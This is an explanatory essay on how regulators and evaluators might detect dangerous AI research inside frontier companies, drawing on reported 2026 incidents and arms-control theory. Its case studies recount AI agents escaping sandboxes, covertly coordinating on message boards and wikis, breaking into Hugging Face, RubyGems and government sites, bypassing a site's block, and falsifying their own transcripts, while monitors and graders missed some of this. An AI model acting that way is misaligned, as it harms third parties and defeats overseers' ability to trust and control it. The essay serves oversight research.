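# Detecting dangerous capability research inside AI companies that publish papers and sell products

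## What there is to detect, and who is looking

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Policy researchers call them frontier developers. They sell chatbots and coding tools, publish scientific papers, and work constantly to improve their models. Often the same people do all of this, using the same code and computers. Some of the work could also give a model, or the people who control it, the means to do great harm. An outsider who wants to know whether that is happening has to distinguish this work from the rest.

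Dangerous capability research means work that gives an AI system, or its makers, abilities that could cause mass harm, whether or not that was the aim. For example, engineers who improve a coding assistant are doing dangerous capability research if the assistant becomes able to break into well-defended computer systems, even if they only wanted fewer bugs. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on hazardous abilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

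OpenAI tracks three areas under that policy, each with a lower alarm level called High and an upper one called Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could help a person with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cyberattack, a model reaches High if it could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems with no person involved. The third area is automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of developing AI. The Critical level there is full automation, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI's concern is that at that speed, new dangers could appear faster than anybody's oversight could find them.

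All of this is dual-use research, meaning research whose results serve both ordinary and harmful purposes. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. The list of areas is not settled, even inside one company. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control, and is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

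### From experiment to product

Work on a new model begins with small experiments, in which researchers try out algorithmic innovations (new methods that get more capability from the same amount of computing) on small models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight high-end AI chips (or the equivalent) to develop, which is roughly one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, so researchers test the promising ones in larger trials that are easier to detect.

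The final training run comes next and produces the model that the company releases. Most people mean this step when they talk about training an AI, but it is a fairly small part of the effort. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that it took about 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, some $500 million out of $5 billion. For two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12 and 23 percent. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently, so their share of the calculations is probably lower than their share of spending. Denain and Wu could estimate the Chinese figures because both companies had to disclose their finances to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Developers seldom publish such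 numbers otherwise.

A finished or half-finished model usually goes to the company's own staff next. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define the term more narrowly, counting only systems available exclusively to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a model that customers can buy but that is also helping to train its successor. They instead count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data.

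Internal models can differ a good deal from the ones on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and models with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Researchers have legitimate reasons to use unguarded versions, including safety testing, so the presence of one is not a violation. Internal use is extensive. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models write over 80 percent of its internal code, and OpenAI reported that the share of its computing devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

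Once a company releases a model as a product, outsiders can examine it. Users complain, academics probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Outsiders learn about it only from what the company chooses to tell them and from the summaries that some state and EU laws now require.

Papers and other published results can appear at any point in the sequence. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model made headlines for its mathematics. The company did not disclose until July that it had temporarily withdrawn the same model from its own staff over safety concerns, as Transformer recounts. Between May and July, anyone following the published results would have known that the model was very good at mathematics but not how it behaved.

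OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's own version of the path in November 2026: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, protection against misuse once customers have access, and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Why release is a late moment to look

Much early AI oversight concentrated on the last of those stages, with developers and the outside groups they worked with testing a model shortly before its public release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had done such testing itself, argued against relying on it in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). Unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, a powerful AI model can do damage before anyone buys it. Thieves can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody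 gave it, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. METR thought tests before release were probably still necessary, but wanted companies to test earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use.

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation group Apollo Research, added an economic argument a few months later. AI researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a company with a system that can do their work gains most by using it for research immediately, and gains further by not selling it to rivals. The most advanced systems will therefore be used inside the company first, and some may never be used anywhere else. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, describes an early case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model with gold-medal results in mathematics that it would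 not release for months.

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product law, from which AI law inherited the assumptions that a company develops a product before deploying it, that the risk comes from customers' use, and that the company's duties begin when the product reaches the market. Internal models don't fit this sequence because they help build later models. A regulator who waits for release sees the result of decisions the company made many months earlier, using tools that nobody outside had examined.

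In 2025 this was largely a forecast, and Stix and colleagues admitted that very little was publicly known about internal use. The evidence since then mostly supports the forecast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents involving models that the public could not use, one of them a break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also acknowledges that limited use by staff exposed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. By September OpenAI had gone further than METR's original request. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic told the news site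 Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

Stix and colleagues' 2025 forecast looks weaker on one point. They thought companies might taper off public releases, but so far companies have not, and Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026. There are still hints of the predicted pattern. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to approved partners, and Business Today, again following Axios, describes the unreleased models at both companies as far more capable than the public ones.

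Looking earlier carries risks. METR concedes that secrecy about a model gives some protection against thieves, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a big shift of computing towards internal use would push competitors to speed up. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details in confidence to regulators and trusted outsiders. That seems workable for most of what an overseer would want, though the public would have to rely on the overseer's word.

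### Hidden, unreported or unplanned

Dangerous capability research can escape outside notice in three quite different ways, and evidence that would expose one may be useless against another.

If a company knowingly hides dangerous research, its statements will be false and its records may be too, so the evidence has to come from sources the company does not control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI activities, stresses that national intelligence services can work without the inspected party's cooperation. Employees can also come forward on their own, although it is easier to encourage them through a programme that the company accepts. Scher adds that financial intelligence might pick up chip rentals or hiring. There is less to find than in a secret weapons programme, because data centres and chips are the only ingredients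 of AI research with a notable physical presence, and research needs relatively few chips.

A team may also do the work openly inside the company while nobody tells anyone outside. Perhaps no rule requires a report, or everyone assumes that another department has sent one. No one has doctored the evidence, and there is plenty of it, because researchers keep notes, code and records of experiments for their own use. But an outsider needs the right to read them and some idea of what to ask for. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, because regulators need information to oversee a company but can compel the company to provide it only through oversight. Their example is a bill in the US Congress that would let officials demand a company's code and models, but only once they knew which company to investigate.

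The remaining possibility is that nobody planned the capability. It appears as models improve, and the developer finds out only by testing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model then unreleased, had shown such advances in coding and cybersecurity that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. The engineers may well have been aiming for better cyber skills, though the announcements don't make this clear, but the company still needed tests to learn how far the model had come. An inspector who had read every research plan and interviewed every employee the week before the tests could not have learned it from them. The useful evidence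 about unplanned capabilities comes from measuring the model itself, repeatedly as it changes.

Real cases can change from one kind to another. A team might discover an ability by accident, delay reporting it, and later have reasons to conceal it. The evidence that could reveal the ability would change even though the model stayed the same.

### Who is looking, and from where

An oversight body is any outsider charged with checking a developer: a regulator, an auditor, a treaty inspectorate or an independent evaluator. AI treaty inspectorates exist only in proposals, such as the draft agreement that Scher uses as a starting point. The other three kinds already exist, and what they can find out depends mostly on how much access they have to the developer.

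Anyone searching for a secret project has no access at all and must rely on intelligence or informants. Academics and journalists work from public output, such as papers, products and company announcements. A regulator may receive written reports. In California, the largest developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and according to Transformer, a single science adviser is responsible for reviewing them. Government testing institutes have a little more access, since they can often try a model before the public does.

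A few evaluators now have access to company premises and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups may be given access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible, depending on the task. OpenAI also plans to add embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

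An oversight body uses its access for verification, which means gathering evidence that lets an outsider justifiably believe or reject a claim of compliance. Verification commonly starts from a declaration, the inspected party's formal statement of what it is doing. A developer might declare some of the items that Charnock and colleagues propose, such as which tasks its internal models perform, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. An inspector could then compare those answers with the company's logs. Finding what a company left out is harder than checking what it declared, and a company cannot declare an ability that it has not yet discovered in its own model.

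The closest access also depends largely on the companies' consent. OpenAI's November agreements support its commitments under a White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies can also withhold access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, did not get Mythos 5.1. Later that month, according to press reports cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

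Audits can establish only a limited amount at present, even when the company is willing and the auditor is capable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it on something important only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

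## Known cases and how each came to light

Audits can establish little at present, so most of what outsiders know about hazardous work inside companies comes from cases that surfaced in other ways. In two older cases, researchers noticed a danger in their own ordinary work and published what they found. The cases from 2026 are less straightforward, and in several, outsiders informed the public before the company did.

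### Two teams that reported on themselves

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, uses a generative AI model that proposes new molecules and normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. In an experiment that Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, the company's researchers made the model favor toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

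According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not whether the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. It is hard to see how any oversight body would have found the experiment without help, because a few hours of computing on a company's usual model leaves no trace outside the building. A week earlier, an inspector would have seen only ordinary drug design. Finding the experiment a week later would have required knowing which results to ask for.

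The second case began in late 2023, when Microsoft scientists were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a toxin. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the scientists found AI protein-design tools could rework dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that the screening missed them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and that the screening software did not catch them consistently.

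The team then followed a practice from computer security, where whoever finds a flaw usually tells the people who can fix it and publishes once there is a fix. Microsoft's scientists worked confidentially with partners from other organisations for about two years, and they developed and deployed patches before their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in Science on 2 October 2025. The patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to still work. The team also controlled access to its data, and Microsoft says the paper went through a modified form of peer review.

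An outsider had a better chance of finding the weakness in this case, because the design tools were open-source and the flaw was in software that DNA companies use every day. A regulator could have tested the screening without access to Microsoft. Inspecting Microsoft itself would have been more confusing. For two years the company ran a confidential project that produced designs for toxic proteins and got them past biosecurity checks, which is exactly what an inspector would be looking for, but the project's purpose was defensive.

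### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company said that the model was too powerful to release widely in a secure way. The concern was its skill at breaking into computer systems, which Anthropic's staff had seen during an internal safety test. They placed the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from everything else, and told it to try to escape. It escaped and reached the internet. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email from the model. The model also posted details of its exploit online.

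Anthropic described the test in the system card, the safety document it published for the model. Because the staff had asked for an escape, the result is evidence of what Mythos Preview could do but only weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. With access to the model, an outside evaluator could probably have found the same ability by running the same test. Without access, the only evidence would have been the model's own posts, which an evaluator would have had no reason to look for.

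### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also grew out of safety testing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models ran as agents, with many copies working on tasks for long periods without a person directing each step. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which are both ordinary aims for a company that sells AI assistants.

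According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

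OpenAI's technical report shows that people inside the company saw parts of the incident early. Around 26 May, during earlier training runs, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal server, another alarm led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the server down and blocked the routes it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

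Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security signals, flagged the intrusion that week. The company reported it to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Commercial AI models couldn't help with the investigation at first because their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack material, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

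OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received another alarm, about agents interfering with its own systems. That activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and the companies did not realise until then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

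OpenAI (2026) disclosed the activity on 21 July, in a statement crediting its security team with discovering it internally. That account is accurate but incomplete. The decisive alarm came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned something else, and the two companies had to compare findings to make the connection. The disclosure came ten days after the break-in began and eight weeks after the first sighting in May. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

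METR's investigation cannot establish who knew what. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the terms excluded the May events and the company's own investigation, so the chronology of alarms relies on OpenAI's own account.

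Even the transcripts were imperfect evidence. Agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and METR says those agents are often unreliable.

I doubt any oversight body would have found this case on its own. Hugging Face saw the damage within days but could not identify the source, and a regulator would have been in the same position. A reviewer inside OpenAI might have taken the June alarm more seriously than the on-call staff did, but only if the reviewer was watching security alerts as well as research.

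### Other companies check their own logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin re-reading its own cyber tests on 23 July, covering 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

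The ordinary work was again safety testing, which Anthropic ran with an outside contractor, Irregular. A misunderstanding between them had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published. In one incident, a public software library automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. An oversight body would have needed the right to search Anthropic's test records, and a reason to do so before OpenAI supplied one. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

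Meta learned from Irregular that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. The news site The Information made the incident public in early August, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). The Information's sources said that the model had altered the victim's internal systems, according to CTV News. Meta blamed the same kind of configuration error at Irregular.

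Three such cases from May involved a Google model, also in tests by Irregular. The programmer Willison (2026), who collects these incidents on his blog, quotes press reports that Google knew about them in July and disclosed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google's explanation was that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

### Strangers find the traces

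In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it as a message board. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over roughly two months. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so the regulator may have learned of the incident from the company before the public knew.

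A week later, three of the researchers traced another attack to OpenAI. RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, had publicly reported a major attack on 12 May and suspended new registrations, but did not know who was responsible. The researchers noticed that many of the malicious packages contained the letters "oai" and had fetched material in much the same way as the wiki agents. OpenAI confirmed the connection and told Reuters that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for benign tasks, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems had noticed the attack almost immediately, but the public did not learn its source for four months.

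Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. The first calls for better record-keeping and the second for a duty to report.

Once people knew what to look for, they found more cases. Volunteers located further sites where agents had gathered (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own platforms and found unauthorised edits, apparently starting on 12 May, and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents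 apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

These searches worked because the agents wrote in public places, often under names that pointed to their maker. Researchers with no access to any company could trace them, but could not have traced agents that left no public text.

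### Discovery routes compared

Government evaluators hardly appear in this record. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident, but it came from the institute's own testing, in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, and a bystander warned publicly that the contribution contained malware. The institute published its findings in early August, which was quick compared with the other cases. The findings revealed something about the companies' models, but they did not uncover anything going on inside a company.

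| Who found it | Cases | What gave it away | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, Microsoft, Mythos Preview, Anthropic's test intrusions | Deliberate experiments and tests, or a search of old records | About two years after the work began at Microsoft; three to four months after Anthropic's earliest intrusions |
| The victim | Hugging Face, RubyGems | Signs of an attack on its own systems | Within days of the attack, but OpenAI's role emerged after ten days for Hugging Face and four months for RubyGems |
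| Independent researchers | The German wiki, OpenAI's role at RubyGems, the Department of Education attempt | Public text, account names and similar methods | About four months after the wiki and RubyGems activity began |
| A government evaluator | The UK institute's own tests | Unsanctioned actions during its test runs | About a week |
| A testing contractor | Meta | Irregular's notice to Meta | After a press report in early August |

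Victims noticed attacks soonest but were the least able to identify the source. The companies had the records that could identify it, but often did not check them until someone else's disclosure prompted them to.

### The cases nobody found

All the cases that victims and independent researchers uncovered had left traces on computers outside the company, so the record heavily overrepresents cyber tests that leaked. Unless the researchers disclosed it, the record would not include an experiment like the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, or a new training method that made a model much more capable while the model stayed inside the company. The absence of such cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

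The number of known cases also depends on which companies have searched for them. Anthropic found its six runs, about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, only because it went back to look. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new OpenAI disclosure framework in September. By mid-October OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. A developer that never reads its logs will list fewer incidents, so OpenAI's having the longest list doesn't show that it is the most dangerous company.

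Even a company that searches for incidents can miss them for months. The four more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October all happened in June, but it discovered three of them only in August or September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four critical. In one of the critical incidents, an agent took hospital data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. Another AI model, which was grading the agent's work, did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

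Companies then decide what to publish. Google thought its three cases did not warrant disclosure, and OpenAI argued after the wiki story that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. Transformer notes that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose an earlier incident, in which an unreleased model publicly posted test results against instructions. The same article quotes a view that US state laws might not have required even the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some editorial judgments in its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

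None of the cases involves a company caught deliberately hiding a dangerous research programme. Such programmes may not exist, or the available methods may not be able to find them. Most of the incidents that surfaced involved agents that acted conspicuously, yet several went unexplained for months.

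## Theory: why mixed research is hard to inspect

To find hazardous work that leaves no trace outside the company, an oversight body would have to inspect the company and recognise the work. Arms control scholars have studied a similar problem for decades, because states that agree to limit a weapon have to tell it apart from ordinary industry.

### Two properties of a technology

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" reveals little about how hard a technology is to police. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace it with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

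The distinguishability of military and civilian uses depends partly on physical form. A battleship, for example, has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs. Distinguishability also depends on whether the two uses develop separately, whether owners deploy the technology in visibly different ways for each use, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A slow conversion gives outsiders time to notice. A technology becomes more integrated as it can do more tasks and as its cost falls, because cheap technologies spread.

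When a technology has low distinguishability, inspectors can learn little from outside, so they need closer access. When it is also highly integrated, that access reveals more than the inspection requires. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns about little besides the nuclear programme. At a commercial drone factory, an inspector checking that nobody is arming the drones also sees the power systems that the company sells and the production lines that an army would rely on in a war. A technology with both problems needs intrusive inspection, which its owners have strong reasons to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

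Even when owners are forced to accept inspection, inspectors must still tell prohibited work from permitted work. After the First World War the Allies gave themselves wide powers to inspect German industry, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both arms and civilian goods. They told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery intended for war material. But many machines served both purposes, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery disguised as railway work.

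### What happened to 29 cases

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, counting 29 episodes in all because some technologies changed over time. They then compared the ratings with the record of arms control.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements. | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections. |
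| High integration | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. Agreements that relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and recent drones. One agreement, on biological weapons, without verification. |

*Dual Use Deception* rates 23 episodes as strong support for its theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contradicting it. This count probably overstates the support. The paper counts motor vehicles as strong support, although it lists no attempt to limit them. It also gives chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology identical ratings. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to distinguish. Yet the paper places chemical technology in the category where the theory expects inspections, and biotechnology in the "dead zone", where it does not. Inspectors check chemical plants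 and no comparable system exists for biology, so these placements fit the outcomes better than the ratings alone would.

Technologies that moved from one box to another are better evidence. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. Because the two were now easier to tell apart, the Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles. In space technology, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the US Space Shuttle.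 Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Leadership changes and social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The two properties explain which kinds of inspection are available better than they predict whether anybody will agree to them.

### Where AI research falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of its purpose would lie deep in source code that states and companies want to protect. In an appendix, they give the same ratings to computer chips and high-performance computers, but they leave both out of their analysis because neither is a weapon. They also warn against reading much into the absence of treaties on these technologies, since states have had little reason to want such treaties. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025)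 goes further, describing civilian and military AI research as completely inseparable.

Inspectors at a frontier developer need to tell hazardous work from ordinary work, whether or not a military is involved, and AI research makes this hard by every test of distinguishability. The two kinds of work use the same chips and code and develop along nearly the same path. Outsiders can't see models that are deployed only internally, and ordinary work can be converted to hazardous work as quickly as it was at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Automated AI research is the extreme case, because making a model better at AI research both improves a product and builds a hazardous capability.

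In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) argues that how easily an AI system's uses can be told apart depends on its stage of development. Data, algorithms and computing power can all serve any purpose, though Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising of the three for telling uses apart. The more general a trained model is, the harder it is to tell what it is for. Later, its customers, the hardware it controls and the company's usage rules can all give clues. Dangerous capability research mostly happens before those clues exist, so an oversight body usually can't rely on them to detect it.

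Large training clusters may be an exception. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that general AI is nearly indistinguishable and will spread everywhere, but argues that a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be much easier to distinguish and less widespread. It would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable chips, and no economy would yet depend on the result. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could remove the need for such large data centres and make the project harder to identify.

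This argument seems right about data centres but too optimistic about the computations run inside them. Outsiders can see a huge data centre and measure the power it draws. But according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors inside would find no physical traces that separate permitted computations from prohibited ones. Integration is also higher than the argument assumes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The machines that would train superintelligence are already part of the economy, even if superintelligence itself is not. A cluster's existence is therefore about as easy to check as a warship's, but its workload is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which puts it in or near the dead zone. Small experiments are even harder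 to detect because they don't need a conspicuous building.

### How reassuring one side can endanger the other

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their arms because they are reluctant to accept inspections, which would show a rival where to strike. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain the rarity, they argue, because a state could always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

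In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches. A deal can hold only if the would-be cheat expects to lose at least as much as it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that fails. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater could lose. W is what the cheater gets once armed, V is what it gets if punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future slightly. The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because beyond some level of openness the watching state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. No deal is possible when the minimum is above the maximum.

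The minimum τ is always below 100 percent and can be quite low. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, W − V = 30, k = 1 and δ close to 1, the deal holds if τ is at least 11 percent. But the model assumes that everyone finds out once the cheat has succeeded, and an AI company's success can stay inside the company. If only monitoring could reveal it, τ would replace the whole bracket, and the minimum in this example would rise to 20 percent.

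Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on arms races that account for nearly 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. In the 1920s and 1930s, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany was weak, and Britain resisted them because they might expose Britain's own weakness. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow the regime. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An AI company that refuses an auditor may likewise be protecting a trade secret, so the refusal is only weak evidence that it is hiding dangerous research.

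Companies more often fear exposing their secrets to a competitor or a thief than to an army. Disclosure is therefore a milder problem for a domestic regulator than for a treaty inspectorate, because a legislature can force a company to admit inspectors and can punish inspectors who leak. Dangerous work is still as hard to recognize as it was in the German factories.

### Better tools and more leakage

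In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman doubted that better analysis would let inspectors learn more while seeing less. A state under inspection used to have a fair idea of what it had to hide. Once the inspecting state can use AI to combine small pieces of information from many sources, any piece may matter, and the inspecting state cannot prove that a given piece is harmless without revealing how good its AI is.

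Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applied this to AI in August 2026. He imagined an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. The tools that would detect an undeclared run could also extract secrets from harmless reports. A series of summary figures might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. The inspected country also has to worry about what future tools could find in the data it hands over.

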